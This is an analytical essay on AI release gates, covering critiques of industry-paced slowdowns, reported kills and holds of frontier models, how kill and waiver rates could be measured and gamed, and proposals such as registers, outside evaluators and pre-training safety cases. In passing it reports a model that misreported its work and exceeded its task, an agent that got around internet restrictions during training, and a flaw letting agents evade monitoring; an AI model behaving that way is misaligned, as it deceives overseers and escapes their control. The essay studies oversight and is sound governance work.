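Some critics see a business motive in these appeals. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic is raising its rivals' costs, because a restriction it has already accepted gives it an advantage once the state imposes it on others. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that heavy regulation will crush small newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere and that commercial races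 are dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

A company that wanted safety and one that wanted protection from competition might ask for the same rule, but the details each supports would help tell them apart. Anthropic's policy, for instance, recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which a company trying to keep out newcomers would have little reason to want.

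Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, provides for regular meetings on safety standards, but it isn't clear that this protects a joint slowdown from such claims. Competition law may therefore stop companies from agreeing to delay, so both release.

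### Delay also withholds benefits

The calculation above leaves out what customers and others lose by waiting. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, argues that failing to build AI deprives people of its benefits. In the example, a week's delay would be a mistake if it cost people outside the company more than $950 million, or $9.50 per user with 100 million users.

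The benefit of releasing a model sooner is its improvement over the model people can already use. A developer could estimate this by offering randomly chosen customers a payment to wait another week, or by giving some of them early access and comparing how much they achieve. Neither method would measure the benefit of a medical discovery to people who never use the model, so researchers would also need to track what scientists do with new models. If most of the benefit comes from a few discoveries, short delays to general release may sacrifice little of it, provided the scientists who make those discoveries get access first.

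### Could reputation and liability be enough?

The developer's share of the harm may be well above 2%. Before Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company's value would probably exceed $1 trillion. If causing a $100 billion disaster reduced that value by 0.5%, shareholders would lose $5 billion, or 5% of the harm, the share at which delay becomes worthwhile. A disaster that people could clearly trace to one company would probably cost it far more. For a very large developer, reputation could be enough to justify the week's delay.

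Liability gives a company less reason to delay a risky model when nobody can tell which model contributed to a crime, or when the harm exceeds the value of everything the company owns. Being careful also protects the company less if a rival's disaster would hurt it almost as much as its own. And liability leads to delay only if the people who approve releases care more about the company's long-term value than about this quarter's sales.

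Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but if every developer tests for only a week, a court may accept a week as reasonable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but insufficient.

Researchers could estimate how much of an incident's harm the developer bears by comparing the fall in its market value, plus any damages it pays, with the total harm. They should also check how far rivals' shares fell, because a fall across the industry would suggest that investors don't distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Investors' response to a delay is also informative, but easy to misread. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day its delay made the news, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, so the rise may not mean that investors reward caution.

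### Does a lone pause help a less careful rival?

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that a pause could leave less careful companies in the lead. Even a delay that looks worthwhile by itself could have this effect. Suppose a careless firm taking the lead would add a 10% chance of another $100 billion disaster, or $10 billion of expected harm. The week's delay in the example has a total benefit of $950 million, so it is still worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a careless firm taking the lead by more than 9.5 percentage points. A week seems unlikely to do that, but a year easily might.

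Every developer can believe it is the careful one, so this argument needs outside evidence. Evaluators could run the same tests on competing models to see whose safeguards are weaker. Researchers could track market share and the gap between models after known delays. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead when it held back its Mythos model earlier in 2026. Karpf still described Anthropic in September as winning the race, while thezvi thought it had struggled against OpenAI that summer. One company's mixed results aren't conclusive, but they don't suggest that a delay of a few months would ruin a developer.

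How rivals respond also matters. Amodei believes careful companies can start a "race to the top", because recruits and customers prefer them and competitors then copy their practices. After Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI quickly promised the same. It would be stronger evidence if a rival with a model ready to sell also chose to wait.

The same disagreement applies to competition between countries. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland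 thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last without an agreement. China's response to a verified but limited American pause could show, before the United States had given up much of its lead, whether restraint makes an agreement more likely.

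## What have AI release gates stopped, and how could kill and waiver rates be measured?

AI developers don't release every model they finish, even though competition gives them strong reasons to. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in safety tests. This is the clearest kill at an AI release gate in 2025 or 2026. The other well-documented decisions were holds or restricted releases, in which the developer limits who can use a model or what it can do.

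| Model | What the developer did | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | Held it back from February to June 2026, giving only selected users access to a preview | Restricted release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Released it in September 2026, but kept its strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group | Restricted release |
| Muse (Meta) | Delayed a launch, as Meta disclosed in September 2026 | Hold |
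| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Cancelled its release in September 2026 | Kill |
| Newer Claude models (Anthropic) | Paused their general release, as Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 | Hold |

The table lists no conditional passes or waivers. Developers may have granted some, since a company has little reason to announce that it released a model that missed a criterion.

There is less evidence from 2025. That June, OpenAI's models were approaching its "High" threshold for dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI later said it had responded with stronger safeguards, more testing and help from outside experts. These steps prepared models to pass the gate, and OpenAI didn't mention stopping any model.

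### GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancelled release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, the model wrote better than OpenAI's earlier ones and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going beyond its task without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports.

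CBS News wrote that OpenAI was holding off on the release, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping it. "Kill" is a better label than "hold" because OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead of repairing this one for a later launch. But the company still has the model and could train it further and release it under another name, in which case the decision would look more like a long hold.

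### GPT-6 Astra: a restricted release

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had passed OpenAI's gate less than four weeks earlier. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test it before release.

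OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this would also prevent some legitimate work on computer defences.

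In August, while OpenAI was still evaluating Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working to make the model generally available. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) quotes him as saying it wasn't a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few". Gatekeepers may find it harder to refuse a model after their chief executive has publicly promised it, though Altman's statement doesn't prove that he had already settled the result, and OpenAI did restrict the release.

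### Holds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's Mythos was in limited use for about four months, from February to June, according to an October post by Amodei cited by Tech Trenches. In June the company released Fable 5, which thezvi's *AI #172* describes as a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards. The restriction therefore ended when Anthropic had a version with safeguards to sell.

In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, weren't good enough for models that capable. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had delayed some launches. This is useful evidence because the company found that its protections fell short of a standard and didn't waive it,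 at least for these models. But Amodei didn't say how many models were waiting or what the standard was.

Less is public about Meta's delay. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited safety and security. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, which gave him a reason to present Meta as careful enough already.

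### Were these decisions really about safety?

Commercial and safety reasons can favour the same decision. Customers don't want an AI agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra's faults made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and preventing "laziness", or giving up too easily. Any developer would have to manage that trade-off to satisfy its customers. OpenAI had also just begun selling GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a new flagship model.

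On the other hand, OpenAI announced the cancellation one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products. A more capable model would have been convenient to show there. Safety was probably the main reason, but cancelling an upgrade is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop a flagship model its revenue depended on.

Anthropic's hold is similarly hard to judge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly, but that the company had kept releasing models in recent months. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Their classifiers may have met the standard, or the hold may have begun after their release, but outsiders can't tell which without dates for the hold.

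It would help to know whether a model had failed a safety criterion that the company set before seeing the results. If the company stopped a model that met all its safety criteria, the reason was probably commercial. If the model had failed one, safety would be a sufficient reason to stop it, even if the delay also helped sales.

### Pauses in training are different decisions

News reports often confuse training delays with release delays. CyberScoop's article on the November essay describes Anthropic's six-week training delay as a delay to a model's public release. Scripps News reports the training delay and the paused releases as two decisions, but someone counting headlines could easily record them as one.

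OpenAI also made several decisions about training:

- In August it paused some training, including work related to Astra, while it strengthened its security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons.
- In September it stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and then paused the training of all its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.
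- On 1 October it resumed training its other models after a security overhaul, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

The decision never to resume that model's training was a kill, but at the training gate. OpenAI had not paused GPT-6.1 Astra's training, so cancelling Astra was a separate decision.

Employees' use of a model also needs its own gate. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. A count of releases would not include this delay, so a developer should report separate rates for training, internal use and release.

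### Why nobody can calculate a rate yet

Calculating a kill rate requires the number of release decisions as well as the number of kills, and developers don't publish the number of decisions. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra was OpenAI's only kill in 2026. The company's kill rate would be 10% if it made ten release decisions that year, but 2% if it made fifty. It's also unclear what counts as one decision. GPT-6 Astra could count as one or three, because OpenAI made separate decisions for the first organisations, ordinary paying customers and the strongest cybersecurity functions.

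The number of kills is also uncertain. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation after the Journal had reported it. If no journalist had heard of a model, a company could cancel it without anyone outside knowing. Teams can also drop a weak model before it reaches the gate. Many of the publicly known security incidents at OpenAI involved internal models that it never intended to release, so the release gate wouldn't have reviewed them no matter how dangerous they were.

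Changing the criteria between versions of a policy can also hide a waiver. Suppose a developer's policy requires its safeguards to block 95% of test attempts at misuse, and the safeguards on a new model block only 91%. If the developer releases the model anyway, it has granted a waiver. If it first lowers the standard to 90%, the model passes without a waiver, although the public gets the same model. A developer can also remove a criterion before any model fails it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

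OpenAI may have lowered its standard for releasing models rated Critical. According to a summary of its Preparedness Framework on Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, OpenAI can't deploy a model with that rating. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and released it with stronger safeguards. But the two ratings may not be comparable. If the earlier rule applied to the danger that remained after safeguards, Astra might have passed it too. Settling the question would require judging Astra by the full text of each version of the framework.

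A developer may revise a standard for a good reason, such as finding that a test was too easy or measured the wrong thing. Whether the revision is a hidden waiver depends mostly on when it happens. Lowering a standard a week after a model fails it is effectively a waiver, even though the same change made a year before the model existed would be a change of policy. An auditor could check for such waivers by scoring every model against both the criteria in force when testing began and those in force when the gatekeepers decided.

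### What developers already publish

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model that describes the model's tests, dangers and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports on their models' dangers and how they control them. These documents can be frank. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra began by stating that the model had reached the Critical level. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, wrote that OpenAI had "disclosed unusually well", including facts against its own interest.

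A system card normally accompanies a release, so a collection of cards consists almost entirely of approvals, and we can't calculate a kill rate from approvals alone. The cards are more useful for measuring the waiver rate, but only if they include each criterion, the date the developer set it and whether the model met it.

The developer also decides what goes into these documents. Anthropic's cards and reports run to hundreds of pages, and the company redacted parts of its August 2026 risk report. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Some redactions are reasonable, since details of a model's weak points could help criminals. But a developer could still say whether it had waived a criterion without explaining how to exploit the weakness.

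### A register of gate decisions

Each developer could keep a register with one entry for each model it seriously considers releasing. It should open the entry when it first plans a release, so that a model dropped before the gate still appears. The right-hand column gives what Mint and CBS News reported about GPT-6.1 Astra, to show how much of the register's information would be new.

| Entry | Why it matters | GPT-6.1 Astra |
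|---|---|---|
| Criteria, and the date fixed | Shows whether the standard changed after the results | Two areas named, but no numerical standard or date |
| Test results | Show whether the model met each criterion | Worse than its predecessor in both areas, no scores |
| Recommendation | Shows what the safety reviewers advised | Researchers raised concerns, no formal recommendation |
| Decision, and the date | Provides the count of kills, holds and waivers | Release cancelled, announced on 28 September |
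| Who decided | Shows whether the sponsor was also the gatekeeper | "The company" |
| Later incidents | Help to identify false passes | None from customers' use, since OpenAI didn't release it |

The entry should also record any condition attached to an approval and the developer's deadline for meeting it. When OpenAI resumed training in October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research hadn't verified its fixes for other weaknesses they had found in its internal systems. Resuming was a waiver or a conditional pass if OpenAI's criteria required that verification, and an ordinary approval if they didn't. An outsider would need to see the criteria to know which it was.

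The Michael Dukakis Institute has proposed a similar record, a Frontier Capability Registry, which would list the systems that have crossed important capability thresholds, along with the evidence, the tools they can use and the safeguards they need. The institute points out that OpenAI rates its own models against its own "Critical" threshold, so outsiders can't compare the rating with another company's. A common registry could help with this. A register of decisions would also include models that were never released and record where executives departed from their reviewers' advice.

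Developers will object that the entries would reveal their plans to rivals. Developers could publish yearly totals immediately and individual entries six months later, and show the full register to outside evaluators in the meantime. Anthropic has already given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models, and it could extend that access to the register.

Recent proposals could make the register easier to fill. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have suitable safeguards before their models pass each new capability threshold, Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4* reports. If developers adopted this, each threshold would require a dated decision that an auditor could count. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, which would make decisions about internal use easier to count.

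### Calculating the two rates

Suppose a register shows that a developer made twenty release decisions. In six of them, the model had missed at least one criterion. The gatekeepers waived the criterion in five cases and killed the model in the other. The rates are

kill rate = 1/20 = 5%

waiver rate = 5/6 ≈ 83%

The waiver rate counts only the six models that missed a criterion. Dividing by all twenty decisions would give 25%, which would make the gate look much stricter than it was. A second developer might have the same kill rate but respond quite differently to failures:

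| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | 20 | 20 |
| Models that missed a criterion | 6 | 6 |
| Waived | 5 | 1 |
| Held or sent back for more work | 0 | 4 |
| Killed | 1 | 1 |
| Kill rate | 5% | 5% |
| Waiver rate | 83% | 17% |

Developer B delayed or repaired most of the models that failed, while Developer A released nearly all of them as they were.

Twenty decisions are too few for a precise estimate. Suppose a developer killed none of its twenty models. If r is the underlying chance of a kill at each decision, the chance of seeing no kills is (1 − r)²⁰. Setting this at 5%, the usual cut-off, gives

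(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 14%

A gate that kills about one model in seven over the long run could therefore go through twenty decisions without a kill. The developer would need 59 decisions in a row without a kill to show with the same confidence that the underlying rate was below 5%. That could take years, and the models and criteria would have changed so much by then that a single rate would mean little.

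For Developer A, the usual 95% range is about 0.1% to 25% for the kill rate and about 36% to nearly 100% for the waiver rate. The waiver range is very wide, but even its lower end suggests that the gatekeepers often waive failures. The waiver rate can therefore reveal a problem while the kill rate is still almost useless.

Pooling decisions from several companies would give a larger sample but could hide differences between the companies. For example, pooling Developers A and B gives a waiver rate of 6 out of 12, or 50%, which does not describe either developer.

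### Measures that don't need many kills

An auditor can learn more from twenty decisions by looking at how the gatekeepers reached them.

**Changed thresholds.** The auditor counts how often the developer raised or lowered a threshold, and how many of those changes came after the developer had test results for a model awaiting release. A lowered threshold that applies to every later model can matter more than several formal waivers.

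**Overruled recommendations.** Safety reviewers write down their advice before the meeting, and the register shows how often the gatekeepers released a model against it. If the reviewers objected to eight of twenty models and the gatekeepers released five of those eight unchanged, the overrule rate is 63%. This measure can reveal a problem that the written criteria don't cover. But reviewers who are usually overruled may stop objecting, so a falling rate isn't necessarily an improvement. The auditor should also check how often reviewers object, and interview some of them privately.

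**Time from warning to decision.** OpenAI announced its concern about Astra on 7 August and began the release 27 days later, on 3 September. OpenAI may have had enough time to improve the safeguards, or the planned launch may have rushed the work. The interval becomes informative when an auditor can compare it with other releases and see what the developer did in the meantime.

The same measure works for training. When the agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in September, the company's monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A developer could practise stopping a run or withdrawing a model and record how long each step takes.

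**Flawed test dossiers.** An auditor could give reviewers dossiers that each contain a deliberate fault, such as a missing test, a score below the standard or results from an older version of the model. The share of faults they catch is a direct estimate of how well they detect bad evidence. If they caught 12 of 20, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. The auditor should include sound dossiers too, because reviewers who reject everything would catch every fault.

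Reviewers would quickly recognise a made-up flagship model, so the auditor could alter sections of real dossiers or use old ones with the names removed. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when, and the auditor must reveal each fault before anyone acts on the dossier. Gatekeepers may still waive a fault that the reviewers have found, so the auditor also needs the waiver and overrule rates.

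Developers already test other defences this way. Before OpenAI resumed training, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. In their own review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. These exercises found faults without waiting for an accident, but they tested computer systems, and a release gate also depends on people who may not want to find a fault.

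### How a developer could game the figures

If regulators or investors begin to treat a high kill rate as a sign of safety, developers will have a reason to inflate theirs. Developer A killed one of its 20 models, a rate of 5%. If it also submitted two hopeless models for review, never meaning to sell them, and then killed both, its rate would rise to almost 14% without making the public any safer.

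A kill quota would encourage this directly. It could also force a careful developer to kill good models. If only one of its twenty models is too dangerous to release, a 15% quota would still make it kill three, including at least two it should have released. A quota also doesn't limit harm, since a company could meet it by killing three minor upgrades and still release a dangerous flagship model.

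The waiver rate is just as easy to manipulate. A developer can set criteria so low or so vague that no model fails them. It can call a waiver a conditional pass and never collect the missing evidence. It can also add trivial criteria that models often fail because of faults engineers can fix in a day. If Developer A sent six more models back for trivial faults, its waiver rate would fall from 5 out of 6 to 5 out of 12, or 42%, although it had waived the same five serious failures.

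An auditor can make this harder by reporting serious criteria separately and treating a conditional pass as a waiver once its deadline expires. To find missing entries, the auditor can compare the register with launch plans, records of computing use and the list of models that staff have tested. The auditor would need an explanation for any model that took months to train and then disappeared without an entry, and for any killed model that had no launch date, no customers waiting and no team preparing to sell it.

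## What would keep an AI release gate able to stop a release?

AI developers have adopted or proposed most of the safeguards that help gates in other fields. Few of them let anyone stop a release that the company's leaders want. Nobody has run a controlled test of these safeguards at an AI developer, so the evidence comes mainly from banks, drug companies and experiments, plus a few months of experience in autumn 2026.

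### Criteria fixed before the results

Before testing starts, the developer would write down what it will measure, what score a model must reach and what happens if it falls short. The developer would also say who may change the criteria, and would treat a missing or unclear result as a failure. Boulding and colleagues found that executives followed a predetermined rule better than one they had set for themselves, and AI developers mostly set their own rules.

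Anthropic's policy shows how such a rule can change. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safety protections by the time a model needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Claude Opus 4 came out with third-level protections in May 2025, the policy described the fourth level's capability thresholds but not the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Because that revision came seven months before the release, it looks less like a hidden waiver than it would if Anthropic had made it after seeing the test results, but the company still needed nobody else's consent to make it.

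Criteria can also be too vague to stop a release. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents dated a day apart. The system card for Mythos 5.2 said that the model had probably not met the threshold, while a filing for investors said that the company had, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build. Both can be true, as Zinner points out, but a gatekeeper needs to know in advance whether the criterion applies to the model under review or to the whole company.

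OpenAI's proposal for common thresholds relies partly on a more exact measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between developers and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold, so it makes sense to combine perplexity with other tests, as OpenAI suggests.

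A stopping rule also needs a working mechanism. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a rule that halts a flagged process if nobody clears it within 30 minutes. A month later, an automatic stop failed during the training run in which an agent got around its internet restrictions. Developers should therefore rehearse stopping a process before they rely on the mechanism.

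### A decision-maker who doesn't answer for the launch

Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. The reviews come at sensible points, but the senior managers who can overrule them are also responsible for OpenAI's sales.

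The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Sam McCandlish, who now holds that post, is a co-founder and leads much of the company's safety work. He knows the models well and colleagues probably listen to him, as they did to Royer's exit champions. But a co-founder is likely to own a lot of shares and have close ties to the people whose work he judges. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves approval to the company's internal councils. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies, in which all three developers said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

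A developer could go further by requiring a second approval from someone whose pay and shares don't depend on the launch. Berg's mortgage study is the best evidence for this, although the risk managers in it were judging new loans rather than a product the bank had spent years building.

The obvious objection is that a person who bears no cost of delay will block too much. Suppose a week's delay would remove some chance of a $100 billion disaster. It would cost the developer $50 million, and everyone together, including customers, $200 million. Three people might then decide as follows:

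| Decision-maker | Share of harm counted | Cost of delay counted | Delays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch executive | 2% | $50 million | 2.5% |
| Someone who weighs everyone's interests | All | $200 million | 0.2% |
| Nervous veto-holder | All | $20 million | 0.02% |

If the veto-holder delays the model when the risk is 0.1%, the mistake leaves everyone a combined $100 million worse off on average. If the launch executive releases it when the risk is 1%, the average loss is $800 million. The executive's mistake is more expensive in this example, unless the veto-holder keeps renewing the delay. At a risk of 0.1%, an eight-week delay would cost $1.6 billion to avoid the same $100 million of expected harm.

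A veto should therefore expire after a few weeks unless its holder gives new reasons in writing. The board can also judge the holder on both the good models she delayed and the bad ones she let through. It shouldn't let the launch executive overrule her without anyone else's agreement, because her veto would then be only advice again.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and the right to publish key findings without editorial control. Anthropic chose Faculty, a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should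 report.

The right to publish was soon under negotiation. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, quotes unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

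Ten days later, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has less access and needs approval to publish.

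Outside evaluators can add to a company's own risk assessment. In a separate assessment, after about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August "understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

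Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would show rivals how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern. One solution would be to let a second evaluator read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

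Evaluators also depend on being invited back. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

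Paying the evaluator adds to this dependence. METR runs on donations and takes no fee, though developers give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A pooled fund wouldn't be enough if each developer still chose its own evaluator, because a strict evaluator could lose the next job. An independent body could pay evaluators and assign them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers whoever pays for the audits.

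Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners are also backed by a regulator that can order changes, while METR can only publish. thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice.

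A developer could give evaluators more influence at the gate by requiring their written opinion before it releases a model and publishing that opinion on launch day. Its leaders could still release the model despite a warning, but customers and investors would know they had ignored it.

### A gate before training

A gate before training can stop a model before most of the money is spent and before anyone has promised it to customers. It can also prevent dangers the model would pose inside the company, which a release gate misses.

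OpenAI has proposed safety cases for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Suppose the claim is that an agent can't escape from its training environment. The developer might argue that the agent has no route to the internet and that monitors would stop it if it found one. The developer would support each step with evidence, such as the results of attempted break-outs, and a reviewer could then challenge each one. In earlier work, Anthropic suggested that a safety case should ideally conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

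OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this is a plan and not yet a strict gate. Reinforcement learning usually follows initial training on large amounts of text, so the developer will already have spent a good deal.

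OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently delayed training. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A good early stage should test a smaller version first in this way. Anthropic postponed its next model's initial training, and no incident had prompted the delay, according to a statement by Amodei that StanislavKrym quotes. These cases show that developers can stop before training, but each company made that decision itself.

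The main weakness of an early gate is that nobody has seen the finished model. A safety case written before training relies on predictions, and OpenAI acknowledges that models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. The developer should therefore state which results would invalidate the case, and stop the run if they appear. Someone outside the training team should also look for flaws, because a sponsor who wants to start training can write a long, persuasive document around a weak argument.

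### A launch plan that can absorb a delay

Gatekeepers can delay a model more easily if the company has already planned for it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model will need four more weeks of work, at $50 million a week. The expected cost is

0.3 × 4 × 50 = $60 million

but the company should be able to afford the full $200 million. It should keep computing power and safety staff available for those weeks, and avoid announcing a launch date or basing bonuses on one. Otherwise a hold will look like a failure by the launch team even when the company always knew it might happen.

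Anthropic has adopted one fixed delay, the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The added staff give the company more capacity to fix problems during a hold, but they don't reserve time before each release. No developer appears to have published such a reserve. If one did, the launch team might spend the extra weeks on new features, so only the gatekeepers should be able to decide when that time is used.

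A developer can also refuse to release a new product more easily if it has another one to sell. Guedj and Scharfstein's research on cancer drugs supports this, and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer can prepare by maintaining its previous model and writing contracts that don't promise customers the new one. This works less well if a rival has made the old model obsolete. The old model also needs its own safety review, because if its safeguards are weak, it may be more dangerous than the one the company is holding back.

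### Permission that runs out

A developer could approve a release for 90 days and require a new decision to continue it. The first approval would list the missing evidence, who must supply it and when. If the evidence didn't arrive, the developer would have to withdraw the model or restrict its use, even if the committee never met.

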